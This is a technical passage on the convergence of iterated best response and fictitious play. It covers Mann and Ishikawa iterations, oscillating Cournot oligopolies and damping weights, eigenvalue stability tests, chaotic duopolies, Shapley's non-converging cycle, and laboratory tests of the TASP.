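Because of this difference, a convergence theorem for equally weighted distributions of play does not automatically cover a recency-weighted average of bids. The difference also affects the stopping rule. Trivedi and colleagues stop when no bid has moved by more than 0.001 for ten rounds in a row, or after 100 rounds. With a weight of 0.25, a move of 0.001 means the current bid is 0.004 away from the computed best response. With fictitious play's weight of 1/101 in round 100, the same move would mean it is about 0.1 away.

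### Mann's and Ishikawa's iterations

In 1953, two years after Brown's article, W. Robert Mann proposed almost the same procedure for a more general problem, finding a fixed point of a given map T. Mann (1953), in *Mean value methods in iteration*, applied T to a weighted average of all earlier points, and not just to the latest one. Rhoades (1991), in *Some Fixed Point Iteration Procedures*, shows that for suitable weights these averages follow

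xₜ₊₁ = (1 − wₜ) · xₜ + wₜ · T(xₜ).

If T is the best-response map and wₜ is 1/(t + 1), this is fictitious play. In *Ishikawa Play*, Lewenberg, Rabinovich and Rosenschein (2013) treat fictitious play as Mann's scheme with the computation divided among the players. They require the weights to go to zero but have an infinite sum.

Because the weights wₜ have an infinite sum, the starting strategy's influence fades to zero. If wₜ were 1/(t + 1)², the sum would be finite, and the starting strategy would keep a share equal to the product of all the factors 1 − wₜ, which is (3/4) · (8/9) · (15/16) ⋯ = 1/2. In the uniform auction with a truthful start, the bids would then settle at 3v/4, halfway between the truthful bid v and the equilibrium bid v/2.

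The weights may have to go to zero, as matching pennies showed, but for many continuous maps a constant weight is enough. Rhoades gives the example T(x) = 1 − x on the interval from 0 to 1. Starting from a, repeating T alternates between a and 1 − a forever, unless a is the fixed point 1/2. With a constant weight w, each round multiplies the distance to 1/2 by |1 − 2w|, so the iteration converges for any w strictly between 0 and 1, and reaches 1/2 in one step when w = 1/2. *The fastest Krasnoselskij iteration for approximating fixed points of strictly pseudo-contractive mappings* (Berinde and Berinde, 2005) shows that a constant weight is enough for a class of continuous maps, and works out which constant is fastest.

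Rhoades reports that Mann's scheme with weights 1/(t + 1) always converges to a fixed point for a continuous map of a closed interval into itself. In more than one dimension, continuity doesn't guarantee convergence, but if the scheme does converge, the limit is a fixed point. If the map is discontinuous, the scheme can converge to a limit that isn't a fixed point. For example, let T(x) be 1 for x strictly between 0 and 1, and let T(0) and T(1) both be 0. The only fixed point is 0, but the averages approach 1 from any start strictly between 0 and 1.

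Ishikawa (1974), in *Fixed points by a new iteration method*, added a trial step:

yₜ = (1 − βₜ) · xₜ + βₜ · T(xₜ),
xₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ) · xₜ + αₜ · T(yₜ).

The method first moves part of the way from xₜ to T(xₜ) and evaluates T there, then returns to xₜ and moves toward the result. The weights must satisfy αₜ ≤ βₜ, βₜ must go to zero, and the products αₜβₜ must have an infinite sum.

The trial step helps when a map leads around its fixed point. Let J turn a point in the plane by 90 degrees about the origin, and let T(x) = x + Jx. The only fixed point is the origin, but from every x the direction to T(x) is at right angles to the direction of the origin. Mann's step gives x + wJx, which is farther from the origin than x for every positive w. Ishikawa's step gives

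x − αβx + α(1 + β)Jx.

The term −αβx pulls the point towards the origin, and the products αβ must sum to infinity so that the total pull is unlimited. With all weights at 0.1, a Mann step increases the distance from the origin by 0.5%, and an Ishikawa step reduces it by 0.4%.

Ishikawa proved convergence for a class of maps on a closed, bounded and convex set. The maps must satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast T can change, and they must be pseudo-contractive, meaning that

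(T(x) − T(y)) · (x − y) ≤ |x − y|²

for all x and y. In other words, when x moves, T(x) may move far sideways, but in the direction of x's own movement it goes no farther than x does. Rhoades cites a pseudo-contractive map for which Mann's scheme with weights 1/(t + 1) does not converge, but that map is discontinuous and so does not meet the Lipschitz condition. The theorem does not cover exact best responses in a finite game such as matching pennies, since these jump from one action to another.

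The extra step also means that each round evaluates T twice. For the functions (1 − x)ᵐ, with m from 7 to 29, Rhoades found that Mann's scheme reached eight-digit accuracy in 9 to 12 rounds, while Ishikawa's took 38 to 42. For increasing functions, Ishikawa's scheme was faster than Mann's, but repeatedly applying the function was faster than both. *On the Equivalence of Mann and Ishikawa Iteration Methods*, by Rhoades and Soltuz, shows that certain versions of the two schemes are equivalent for several other classes of maps.

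### The Ishikawa Play experiments

Lewenberg and colleagues tested whether the trial step helps in games. They generated two-player games with random whole-number payoffs from 0 to 99 and kept those with a unique equilibrium. Their library had 10,000 games with two to five actions per player and no private information, and 5,000 Bayesian games with two types and two actions per player. For each size of game, they took 300 games and ran each one 100 times, with 5,000 rounds per run. They measured error by the per-type ε.

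They tried three maps in place of T. The first was the exact best response, with ties split evenly. The second was a smoothed best response, which gives better actions higher probability. The third, continuous better response, starts from the current mixed strategy and adds to each action's probability the amount by which that action's payoff would exceed the current strategy's, or zero if it would not. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This map changes a strategy gradually and leaves an equilibrium unchanged.

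In the games without private information, Lewenberg and colleagues compared the two schemes using continuous better response. Ishikawa's scheme had smaller errors than Mann's, and its advantage grew with the size of the game. In the Bayesian games, Mann's scheme did better with exact best responses, while Ishikawa's did better with smoothed best responses and much better with continuous better response. The distance from the strategies to the true equilibrium showed the same pattern.

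They also played the methods against each other, with each player learning only from the actions it observed. Fictitious play earned more than its equilibrium payoff against the plain version of Ishikawa's scheme with exact best responses. A version that mixed in the frequencies of past actions exploited fictitious play instead.

These results are weak evidence for the trial step, because the weights differed too. Lewenberg and colleagues used 1/√(t + 1) for both of Ishikawa's weights, whereas fictitious play uses 1/(t + 1). Over 5,000 rounds, the larger weights add up to about 140 and the smaller ones to about 9. A map that changes strategies gradually needs many large steps, so the larger weights alone could explain much of the advantage with continuous better response. A fair test would also run Mann's scheme with the larger weights, and would count evaluations of the map instead of rounds.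 The Bayesian games were also tiny, with two types and two actions per player, so a pure strategy in them is far simpler than a bidding curve.

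## Overshooting when strategies are unbounded

Best responses can overshoot the equilibrium. When rivals supply too little to a market, each firm does best to fill part of the gap, assuming the others won't change their supply. If many firms respond at once, together they supply far too much, and in the next round they all cut back too far. Repeated best response can then move away from an equilibrium that is simple to write down.

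Suppose n firms make the same product and each chooses a quantity. The price is a minus the total quantity. A firm's type is its cost per unit, c, which only that firm knows, and the costs are independent draws from one distribution. If each rival produces q̄ on average, a firm with cost c that produces q expects a profit of

q · (a − c − q − (n − 1)q̄),

which is largest at

q(c) = (a − c − (n − 1)q̄)/2.

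For now, quantities can be any real numbers, even negative ones. The best response depends on the rivals' strategies only through their mean output. Whatever that mean is, q(c) falls by half a unit for each extra unit of cost, so the slope is right after one round and only the level can still be wrong. It is therefore enough to follow the mean output x of a typical firm. Averaging q(c) over costs gives the map

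x → (A − (n − 1)x)/2,

where A is a minus the mean cost. Its fixed point is x = A/(n + 1). If x is too high by d, each firm's rivals together produce (n − 1)d too much, and each firm offsets half of that. The next error is therefore

−(n − 1)/2 · d.

With two firms, the error halves each round and changes sign. With three it keeps its size forever, and with four it grows by half each round. Starting from zero output, the mean develops as follows, in units of A:

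| Round | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.313 | 0 | −0.813 |
| 5 | 0.344 | 0.5 | 1.719 |
| Equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The economist Reghinos Theocharis published these three cases in 1960 for firms whose costs are known. Private costs leave the multiplier unchanged because each firm responds only to its rivals' expected output. Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz, in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, point out that Tord Palander had made a more general version of the argument in Swedish in 1939. Palander's condition for stability is that n − 1 times the slope of a firm's best response (−1/2 here) must be below 1 in absolute value.

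The instability comes from simultaneous updating. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, note that firms reach the equilibrium if they update at different times. Starting from zero, four firms that take turns choose mean outputs of 0.5A, 0.25A, 0.125A and 0.063A in the first pass. In the second pass they choose 0.28A, 0.27A, 0.20A and 0.13A, which are much closer to the equilibrium mean of 0.2A. But a program that stores one strategy for all the firms to save work cannot update them in turn, because any change to that strategy applies to every firm at once.

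In *Interbank Lending Games*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a similar game in which banks choose how much to lend. They prove that best responses converge when one bank moves at a time. For simultaneous moves, they instead use a method in which each bank adjusts its loans in the direction that raises its own payoff.

### A floor under output

Firms cannot produce negative quantities. If mean output cannot fall below zero, the map for four firms becomes

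x → max(0, (A − 3x)/2).

From zero, the firms jump to A/2. Their best response to that would be −A/4 if output could be negative, so they produce nothing, and then they jump to A/2 again. A firm with average costs would produce A/2 as a monopolist. When all four firms produce that much, the total is 2A, twice the amount that would push the price down to average cost.

The floor keeps the swings in output from growing without limit, but it doesn't stop the cycling. Even if the firms start at 0.21A, only 5% above the equilibrium, their mean output reaches zero in the ninth round, and from then on they follow the same cycle.

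In a Bayesian game, the floor applies to each type separately. The cycle is unchanged if no possible cost is above a or more than A/2 below the mean. If some costs are lower than that, firms with those costs keep producing in the rounds when the others stop. The floor can also help the iteration converge if it binds for many types at the equilibrium, because a firm that produces nothing does not react to small changes in its rivals' output. The multiplier is then −(n − 1)/2 times the probability that a firm produces. With four firms, the iteration converges from nearby starts if that probability is below two thirds.

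Liu and colleagues prove that, when costs are known but may differ, simultaneous best responses with a floor at zero always approach either an equilibrium or a cycle of length two. An argument from Cánovas and colleagues explains why when all outputs start at zero. Higher output by rivals lowers a firm's best response, so if all outputs start higher, they are at least as high two rounds later. Outputs are zero in round 0 and cannot be lower in round 2, so they never fall from one even round to the next. By the same reasoning, they never rise from one odd round to the next. Both sequences are bounded, so both converge. If their limits are equal, that limit is an equilibrium. Otherwise, the firms' outputs approach a cycle that alternates between the two limits.

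The costs determine which of these happens. In an example from Cánovas and colleagues, a is 1, three firms have a cost of 0.5 and the fourth has a cost of 0.2. Starting from zero, the firms approach a cycle in which the low-cost firm alternates between 0.1 and 0.4 and the others between 0 and 0.2. If the other three firms have a cost of 0.8 instead, they leave the market for good, and the low-cost firm settles at its monopoly output of 0.4.

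### How much damping is enough

With an update weight of w, the old error keeps a share of 1 − w and the new best response contributes w times −(n − 1)/2. The multiplier is therefore

(1 − w) − w(n − 1)/2 = 1 − w(n + 1)/2.

It lies strictly between −1 and 1 exactly when

0 < w < 4/(n + 1).

*A linear oligopoly model with adaptive expectations* proves the same limit for firms that gradually revise what they expect their rivals to produce. The weight must be below 0.8 for four firms and below about 0.36 for ten. A weight of 0.5, the baseline that Bosshard and colleagues use in auctions, would converge with up to six firms. With seven, the mean output would oscillate forever.

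Setting w = 2/(n + 1) makes the multiplier zero, so one update brings mean output exactly to equilibrium. Other errors take longer to disappear. An error in how a strategy varies with cost is multiplied by 1 − w each round. A difference between two firms' mean outputs is multiplied by 1 − w/2, because an undamped update would halve it. For 100 firms, this w is about 0.02, and a difference between two firms then takes about 70 rounds to halve.

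Matsumoto and Szidarovszky (2018), in *Price and Quantity Competition in Dynamic Oligopolies with Product Differentiation*, allow for products that are only partly interchangeable. They use a number γ for how strongly a rival's output lowers a firm's price, relative to the effect of the firm's own output. The limit on the weight becomes

w < 4/(2 + (n − 1)γ),

which is 4/(n + 1) for identical products. Four firms with γ = 0.5 need no damping at all.

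Matsumoto and Szidarovszky also let each firm have its own weight. For identical products, their stability condition is then that the sum of wₖ/(4 − wₖ) over all firms is below 1. A firm that does not damp adds 1/3 to this sum. If three of four firms don't damp, their terms already sum to 1, so the fourth cannot stabilise the market, however small its weight. If only two don't damp, the other two can stabilise it by both using a weight below 4/7.

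With fictitious play's weights of 1/(t + 1), mean output converges to equilibrium for every n. Round t multiplies the error by 1 − (n + 1)/(2(t + 1)), which is between 0 and 1 once t is large enough, and the weights sum to infinity, so the error goes to zero. With four firms starting from zero, mean output is 0.25A, 0.208A, 0.203A and 0.202A after the first four updates.

With many firms, however, the early weights are far too large. With 100, the error in the mean grows more than a trillionfold over the first 24 updates and falls below its original size only after 48 updates. Restricting strategies to be nonnegative prevents this, because mean best responses and their averages then stay between 0 and A/2. The fixed-point result that Rhoades reports for continuous maps of an interval guarantees convergence in that case too.

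In continuous time there is no overshooting, because the firms react to every change as it happens. The error in the mean shrinks at the rate (n + 1)/2, so convergence is faster with more firms. Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) describe how McManus and Quandt corrected Theocharis on this point in 1961. With continuous adjustment, the equilibrium is stable for any number of firms, at any speeds of adjustment.

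### The eigenvalue test

Most best responses are nonlinear, but a smooth one is nearly linear close to an equilibrium. A program stores a profile of strategies as a list of numbers, such as each firm's output at each cost on a grid. The derivative of the best-response map is then a matrix J, which shows how much each number in the best response changes when each number in the current profile changes. A small error e in the profile becomes approximately Je after one round.

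J multiplies errors in particular directions by its eigenvalues. In the quantity-setting example, these are −(n − 1)/2 for a shift in all firms' mean outputs, 1/2 for differences between firms, and 0 for errors in how a strategy varies with cost. If an eigenvalue is complex, the error rotates, for instance from one player's strategy to the other's and back with the opposite sign. Iterated best response converges from nearby starts if every eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value. If any eigenvalue is above 1 in absolute value, almost every nearby start leads away from the equilibrium.

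Damping replaces each eigenvalue λ by 1 − w + wλ. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026), a paper on neural networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, shows that the result is below 1 in absolute value exactly when

w · |λ − 1|² < 2(1 − Re λ),

where Re λ is the real part of λ. If Re λ is below 1, the right side is positive and every sufficiently small w satisfies the condition. If Re λ is 1 or more, no positive w does. Geometrically, damping moves λ along a straight line towards the number 1, which lies on the edge of the unit circle. The line passes through the inside of the circle only if it approaches 1 from the left.

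| Eigenvalues | Without damping | Constant weights that converge |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 (mean output of four firms) | error changes sign and grows | below 0.8 |
| 2i and −2i | error rotates and grows | below 0.4 |
| 1 + i and 1 − i | error rotates and grows | none |
| 2 | error grows in one direction | none |

*Learning in Markets* (2021) studies a duopoly in which the price is inversely proportional to total output and the firms differ in ability, which is equivalent to a difference in costs. It finds that behaviour near the equilibrium depends on whether the ratio r of their abilities exceeds 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. Above that ratio, undamped best responses spiral outwards. The eigenvalues are ±i(r − 1)/(2√r). Because their real part is zero, damping works for every r, provided the weight on the best response is below 8r/(r + 1)². This limit is about 0.66 when one firm is ten times as able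 as the other.

*Co-primary Spectrum Sharing for Inter-operator Device-to-Device Communication* (Cho, Koufos and colleagues, 2016) studies several mobile phone operators negotiating how much radio spectrum each will contribute to a shared pool. Repeated best responses may fail to converge because the operators overreact to one another's offers, but a small enough weight makes the offers converge if the largest eigenvalue is below 1.

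An eigenvalue of 2 arises when players reinforce each other. Suppose each of two partners does best by putting in twice the other's effort, so the only equilibrium is zero effort. If both start with one unit, damping only slows the growth to a factor of 1 + w per round. Fictitious play also fails to converge, since both efforts are (t + 2)/2 after t updates.

The eigenvalues at an equilibrium are unknown until the equilibrium is found, but a program can estimate the largest one from its own steps. In the table for four firms, mean output changes by 0.5A, then −0.75A, then 1.125A, so each change is −1.5 times the one before. For a real eigenvalue λ, the best weight is 1/(1 − λ), which here is 0.4, and one update with that weight moves output from zero to 0.2A. When the error has components with different eigenvalues, no single weight removes them all in one update. Sager and colleagues use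 weights between 0.15 and 1 in their biological games. They treat the method as a heuristic and check each result for profitable deviations.

### Chaotic best responses

In the quantity-setting example, a firm's best response always falls when its rivals produce more. In some other games, the best response first rises and then falls, and repeating it can produce chaos, where the path never settles or repeats and a tiny change in the starting point eventually leads to a very different path. According to Agliari, Gardini and Puu (2006), David Rand suggested in *Exotic phenomena in games and duopoly models* (1978) that two firms with such best responses could produce cycles of any length as well as chaos.

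Matsumoto (2004), in *Statistical Dynamics in Piecewise Linear Cournot Game with Heterogeneous Duopolists*, gives an example that one can follow by hand. Each firm's production cost depends on the other's output. For one choice of the parameters, firm X's best response to an output y is 0.75y. Firm Y's best response to an output x is 4x − 1 for x between 1/4 and 1/2, and 2(1 − x) for x between 1/2 and 1. The two equilibria with positive output are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.375, 0.5). Combining the two best responses shows how firm Y's output changes over two rounds:

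y → 3y − 1 if y is at most 2/3, and 2 − 1.5y otherwise.

This map keeps y between 0.5 and 1, but both its slopes exceed 1 in absolute value, so nearby paths separate. Starting from 0.700, firm Y's output in every second round is 0.950, 0.575, 0.725 and 0.913. Starting from 0.701, it is 0.949, 0.577, 0.732 and 0.902. By round 16, the first path is at 0.978 and the second at 0.773.

Damping replaces the chaos with convergence near one of these equilibria but not near the other. At (0.6, 0.8) the eigenvalues are about ±1.22i, so any weight below 0.8 gives convergence from nearby starts. At (0.375, 0.5) they are about ±1.73, and the positive one prevents convergence at every weight. A program may therefore never find the second equilibrium, however many starting points it tries. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2010), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, warn more generally that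 methods based on repeated best responses have trouble finding all the equilibria of games with several players.

Averaging the outputs of an undamped run cannot replace damping. For almost every start between 0.5 and 1, the long-run averages are 0.5625 for firm X and 0.75 for firm Y, both below the equilibrium outputs of 0.6 and 0.8. The averages do have the same ratio as the equilibrium outputs, as Matsumoto finds in general for this model.

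*A robust route to randomness in a simple Cournot duopoly game* (Radi, Gardini and Goldbaum, 2023) shows that chaos can occur even with linear demand and a constant cost per unit. In the model, a firm does not know how strongly output affects its price, and it chooses the quantity with the best worst-case profit. Which case is worst depends on the rival's output, so the firm's best response falls, rises and falls again as the rival produces more.

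Rose-Anne Dana and Luigi Montrucchio's *Dynamic complexity in duopoly games* (1986) connects these paths to firms that look ahead. It considers two firms that maximise discounted profits over an infinite future, with strategies that depend only on the current state. When the firms take turns and give little weight to the future, any pattern of behaviour is possible, including chaos. As that weight goes to zero, their behaviour approaches ordinary repeated best response.

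For two players who each choose a single number, small steps remove the chaos. Corchón and Mas-Colell (1996), in *On the stability of best reply and gradient systems*, prove that continuous-time best-response dynamics then converge to an equilibrium, unless actions grow without bound, as in the example of the two partners. When best responses are smooth, any patch of starting points shrinks in area at a constant rate as the points move, because a player's best response does not depend on her own current action. Closed paths are therefore impossible, since the area inside one would stay the same. With three players this argument no longer rules out chaos, and they show that one can construct chaotic examples even under strong restrictions on demand and costs.

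## Shapley's cycle

Fictitious play can circle an equilibrium forever when each player has three actions, even though its steps shrink to zero. A mixed strategy over two actions is a single number, but with three actions each player has two numbers to adjust. Shapley gave the first example, a game with three actions per player, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964). Robinson had proved convergence for zero-sum games, and K. Miyasawa had recently proved it for two players with two actions each, which fitted an earlier conjecture that fictitious play always converges.

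Each player chooses 1, 2 or 3. Player 1 gets 1 if the choices match. Player 2 gets 1 if his number is just below hers, counting 3 as just below 1. These outcomes are (1,3), (2,1) and (3,2), with player 1's choice written first. All other payoffs are zero. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with probability one third, and each expects a payoff of 1/3. Neither player has private information, so this is a Bayesian game with one type per player, and convergence cannot be proved for all Bayesian games.

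In fictitious play, player 1 chooses whatever player 2 has chosen most often so far. Player 2 chooses the number just below player 1's most frequent choice, with 3 counted as just below 1. Suppose they start at (1,1). Player 2 moves to 3, and player 1 stays at 1 until player 2 has chosen 3 more often than 1, then moves to 3 as well. Once 3 is player 1's most frequent choice, player 2 moves to 2, and the cycle continues in the same way. The lengths below assume that an indifferent player repeats the last action.

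| Choices | Who wins | Who switches next | Rounds, first turn | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | player 1 | player 2, to 3 | 1 | 29 | 315 |
| (1,3) | player 2 | player 1, to 3 | 2 | 44 | 463 |
| (3,3) | player 1 | player 2, to 2 | 4 | 66 | 680 |
| (3,2) | player 2 | player 1, to 2 | 7 | 98 | 998 |
| (2,2) | player 1 | player 2, to 1 | 12 | 145 | 1,464 |
| (2,1) | player 2 | player 1, to 1 | 19 | 214 | 2,147 |

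The loser of each run always makes the next switch. The players never choose (1,2), (2,3) or (3,1), where both get nothing, so their payoffs add up to 1 in every round. At the equilibrium, their payoffs would add up to only 2/3 on average.

### How fast the runs grow

The run at (3,3) ends when player 1 has chosen 3 as often as 1. At the end of the previous run at (2,2), she had chosen 2 and 3 equally often. The run at (2,1) then put 2 ahead of 3 by the length of that run. By the end of the run at (1,1), she had chosen 1 as often as 2, and the run at (1,3) increased the lead of 1 over 3 by its own length. The run at (3,3) must therefore be as long as the runs at (2,1) and (1,3) combined.

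The same argument works for every run. If rₙ is the length of the nth run,

rₙ = rₙ₋₁ + rₙ₋₃.

From the fifth run on, the runs in the table are three rounds longer than this, because the indifferent players wait for a strict lead before switching. The extra rounds soon make no difference. If each run is in the limit θ times as long as the one before, dividing the equation by rₙ₋₃ gives

θ³ = θ² + 1,

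so θ is about 1.466. A full turn has six runs and takes about θ⁶ ≈ 9.9 times as long as the previous turn.

This growth prevents convergence. Runs also get longer in matching pennies, but only by two rounds each time, so a single run becomes a negligible part of the history. In Shapley's game, the latest run always makes up about 32% of all rounds so far. Each player keeps the same choice for two runs in a row and then switches, by which point those two runs make up about 53% of all rounds so far.

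The frequency of each choice therefore keeps swinging between about 0.13 and 0.59. When player 2 is about to switch from 1 to 3, player 1's frequencies of 1, 2 and 3 are about 0.41, 0.41 and 0.19, and player 2's are 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. These frequencies are one corner of the closed path that the pair of strategies approaches. The path is a hexagon, with one corner for each of the six switches. It does not pass through the equilibrium, where all six frequencies are 1/3.

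### Other payoffs, ties and timing

The payoffs need not be exactly zero or one. Shapley considers a class of games in which, against each choice j of player 2, player 1 gets aⱼ for choosing the same number, bⱼ for the number just above and cⱼ for the number just below, with aⱼ > bⱼ > cⱼ. Against each choice i of player 1, player 2 gets αᵢ for choosing the number just below, βᵢ for the same number and γᵢ for the number just above, with αᵢ > βᵢ > γᵢ. The runs occur in the same order as before.

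During a run at (1,1), choice 1 gains a₁ − c₁ on choice 3 in every round, measured by what each would have earned player 1 so far. During the run at (1,3) that follows, choice 3 gains a₃ − b₃ per round. It has to make up at least the ground it lost at (1,1), so the run at (1,3) is at least (a₁ − c₁)/(a₃ − b₃) times as long. Multiplying the six bounds of this kind shows that each run is longer than the run at the same pair one turn earlier by a factor of at least

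∏ᵢ (aᵢ − cᵢ)(αᵢ − γᵢ) / ((aᵢ − bᵢ)(αᵢ − βᵢ)).

Every c is less than the corresponding b, and every γ is less than the corresponding β, so the product is greater than 1. For the zero-one game the product is exactly 1, so that game needs the more exact calculation.

Shapley notes that the proof does not depend on how the players break ties, and that minor changes adapt it to players who take turns. Brown's original version of fictitious play therefore also fails to converge. The proof allows runs of fractional length too, so the continuous-time version fails as well. On the time scale of the best-response dynamics, where t rounds take about ln t units of time, the runs of the zero-one game approach a constant length of about 0.38 units, and a full cycle takes about 2.3.

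*Fictitious Play and No-Cycling Conditions* (Monderer and Sela, 1997) gives a shorter proof for some of these games. It first shows that in a two-player game without ties in the payoffs, a player switches only to an action that would have been better against the rival's latest choice. The old action was still the best one a round earlier, so only the latest choice can have made the new action better. Now let a = 3, b = 2 and c = 0 for every choice, and give player 1 a fourth action that always gives her 1.8. On the cycle she gets 2 or 3 in every round, so she never switches to the fourth action. But if player 2's frequencies approached one third each, player 1's three original actions would give her about 1.67 on average, and she would have to switch. The frequencies therefore cannot approach the equilibrium.

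Shapley suspected that fictitious play can fail only in games that combine coordination and competition. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise for the version of his game with payoffs 2, 1 and 0, by writing it as a sum of three games. In the first, both players lose 1 in the three cells that the cycle avoids and gain 0.5 in the other six. In the second, one player gains 0.5 and the other loses 0.5 in each of those six cells. The third gives both players 1 whatever they do. Fictitious play converges in each of these games but not in their sum.

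Sparrow, van Strien and Harris (2007), in *Fictitious Play in 3×3 Games*, change the mixture gradually. Starting from the zero-one game, they give the player who wants to match a payoff of β in the three cells where both players originally got zero, and they subtract β from the other player's payoff whenever the choices match. At β = 0, they prove that continuous-time play converges to Shapley's cycle from all starting points except a set of measure zero. As β rises, the hexagon shrinks, reaching the equilibrium point at about 0.618. At that value the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, and play converges to the equilibrium. Between about 0.618 and 0.915 play is chaotic, and for larger β the players typically settle into a different six-step cycle.

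### Small steps without convergence

Fictitious play eventually passes any test that checks only whether beliefs change little from one round to the next. As Monderer and Sela note, the distance between a player's successive beliefs is at most 2/(t + 1) after round t, so after a thousand rounds no frequency can change by more than 0.001 in a round.

In Shapley's game such a test can be met even sooner. Trivedi and colleagues stop their damped bids after ten rounds with no move above 0.001. Under that rule, fictitious play from (1,1) stops in round 625, during the second turn. Player 1's frequencies are then 0.12, 0.60 and 0.28. Player 2's strategy earns 0.38 against them, but he could earn 0.60 by always choosing 1. The program would report convergence to a profile from which player 2 can gain 0.22.

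Dividing each step by its weight gives the distance to the best response, but this distance does not reliably show whether play has converged. In matching pennies it never goes to zero, even though the average strategies in fictitious play converge to the equilibrium.

The gain from deviating goes to zero in matching pennies, but on Shapley's hexagon at least one player can always gain about 0.14 or more.

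Plotting the frequencies may not reveal the problem either, since each turn takes much longer than the last. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, ran the version with payoffs 2, 1 and 0. After 100,000 rounds, player 1's frequencies were 0.31, 0.60 and 0.09. After a million, they were 0.39, 0.06 and 0.55. In this version, each run is eventually about 2.5 times as long as the last, so a full turn takes about 270 times as long as the one before. A plot of only the last few thousand rounds before either point would have shown almost constant frequencies.

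### Random starting points

Ganzfried also ran the same game from 100,000 random pairs of mixed strategies, for 100,000 rounds each. At the end of 33,403 runs, neither player could gain as much as 0.0001 by changing strategy. This is compatible with the theorem of Sparrow and colleagues that almost no starting point leads to the equilibrium, because the theorem is about continuous time and the successes depend on the size of the first few discrete steps.

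After a relabelling of the actions, the rules of this game are the same for both players. Each gets 2 for choosing the number just below the other's, 1 for the number just above, and 0 for the same number, where 3 counts as just below 1. Suppose that both players' first replies are 3. Each then does best with 2, and after that with 1. Over these three rounds, each number gains 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 in total payoff, so the comparison between them is the same as at the start and both players choose 3 again. They repeat the three rounds forever, always choosing the same number as each other. They earn nothing, but the frequency of each number converges to one third.

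Chen and colleagues describe this three-step loop for players who start with the same choice. With random starts, each player's first reply is equally likely to be any of the three numbers, so the two replies agree with probability 1/3, which matches Ganzfried's 33.4%. If the replies differ, the players land on one of the six cells of Shapley's cycle and never leave the cycle.

The loop persists because Ganzfried's random start counts as only one round of play. The players begin with different beliefs, but the difference is too small to make one switch before the other. If the start counted as a thousand rounds, one would almost always switch in an earlier round than the other, and a single such switch is enough to put them on Shapley's cycle. In continuous time, any difference between their switching times puts them on the cycle.

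The way ties are broken also matters. According to Ganzfried, play doesn't converge from any pure starting profile or from the equilibrium itself, whereas Chen and colleagues say it converges when both players start with the same choice. From such a start, all three numbers are tied after two rounds, and the program's tie-breaking rule determines whether the players choose the same number again in the next round.

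Ganzfried recommends running the program from several random starts and keeping the result with the smallest gain from deviating. With three starts in this game, the chance that all fail is about 30%. Trying more starts takes little computation, but the success rate of one third may not hold for other payoffs. Ganzfried suspects that the rest of Shapley's class behaves similarly, but the three-round loop works because each number's total grows by the same amount for both players, and unequal payoffs generally make these amounts differ.

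### Averaging over the cycle

Damped best response with a constant weight still cycles, but the turns stop getting longer, so one can average the strategies over many turns. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009), in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, study this average for a class of symmetric games that generalises rock-paper-scissors. Andrea Gaunersdorfer and Josef Hofbauer had shown in 1995 that the best-response dynamics in some of these games approach closed paths, which they named Shapley polygons. Benaïm and colleagues prove that, as the constant weight goes to zero, the average of play converges from almost all starts to the time average of the polygon, or TASP. With fictitious play's shrinking weights, the average has no such limit because the latest turn always dominates it.

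In one of their examples, a player who uses the row action gets these payoffs:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −3 | 1 | 0 |

The equilibrium probabilities are 0.28, 0.31 and 0.41. The strategies instead approach a triangle with corners at (0.60, 0.10, 0.30), (0.22, 0.67, 0.11) and (0.08, 0.23, 0.69), and the TASP is about (0.29, 0.34, 0.37). The TASP is so close to the equilibrium that someone who looked only at averages could easily think play had converged.

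In Shapley's zero-one game, symmetry makes the time average exactly one third for each choice, so the average is the equilibrium even though the strategies never come near it. Benaïm and colleagues give an example where the average is far from the equilibrium. They add a fourth action to a symmetric rock-paper-scissors game. The equilibrium gives this action a probability of 17/20, but its probability goes to zero on the cycle, and the TASP is one third on each of the other three. Against that average, the three original actions each have a payoff of −2/3 and the fourth has a payoff of −0.1. A player could gain about 0.57 by switching to the fourth action, so a check for profitable deviations would reject the average.

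### Laboratory tests

The same fourth action makes the theory easy to test with people. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, had participants play rock-paper-scissors with an extra action called Dumb, which is never the best reply to any single action. They matched the players at random and used two versions of the game:

| | Stable game | Unstable game |
|---|---|---|
| Tie between rock, paper or scissors | 60 | 90 |
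| Win | 150 | 120 |
| Loss | 0 | 0 |
| Rock, paper or scissors against Dumb | 20 | 20 |
| Dumb against rock, paper or scissors | 90 | 90 |
| Dumb against Dumb | 0 | 0 |
| Frequency of Dumb in equilibrium | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Frequency of Dumb predicted by fictitious play | 1/2 | 0 |

Both games have the same equilibrium, in which every action has an expected payoff of 45. In the unstable game, a win gives only 30 more than a tie, while a loss gives 90 less. With these payoffs, fictitious play moves away from the equilibrium towards a triangle on which nobody plays Dumb.

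Cason and colleagues ran each game at two exchange rates between experimental money and dollars, one 2.5 times the other. Higher stakes should make people choose the better action more reliably. If people are near an equilibrium with some noise, higher stakes should bring them closer to the exact equilibrium in both games. If they learn by a noisy form of fictitious play, higher stakes should bring them closer in the stable game but drive them farther away in the unstable one, because enough noise makes the cycle disappear and higher stakes reduce the noise.

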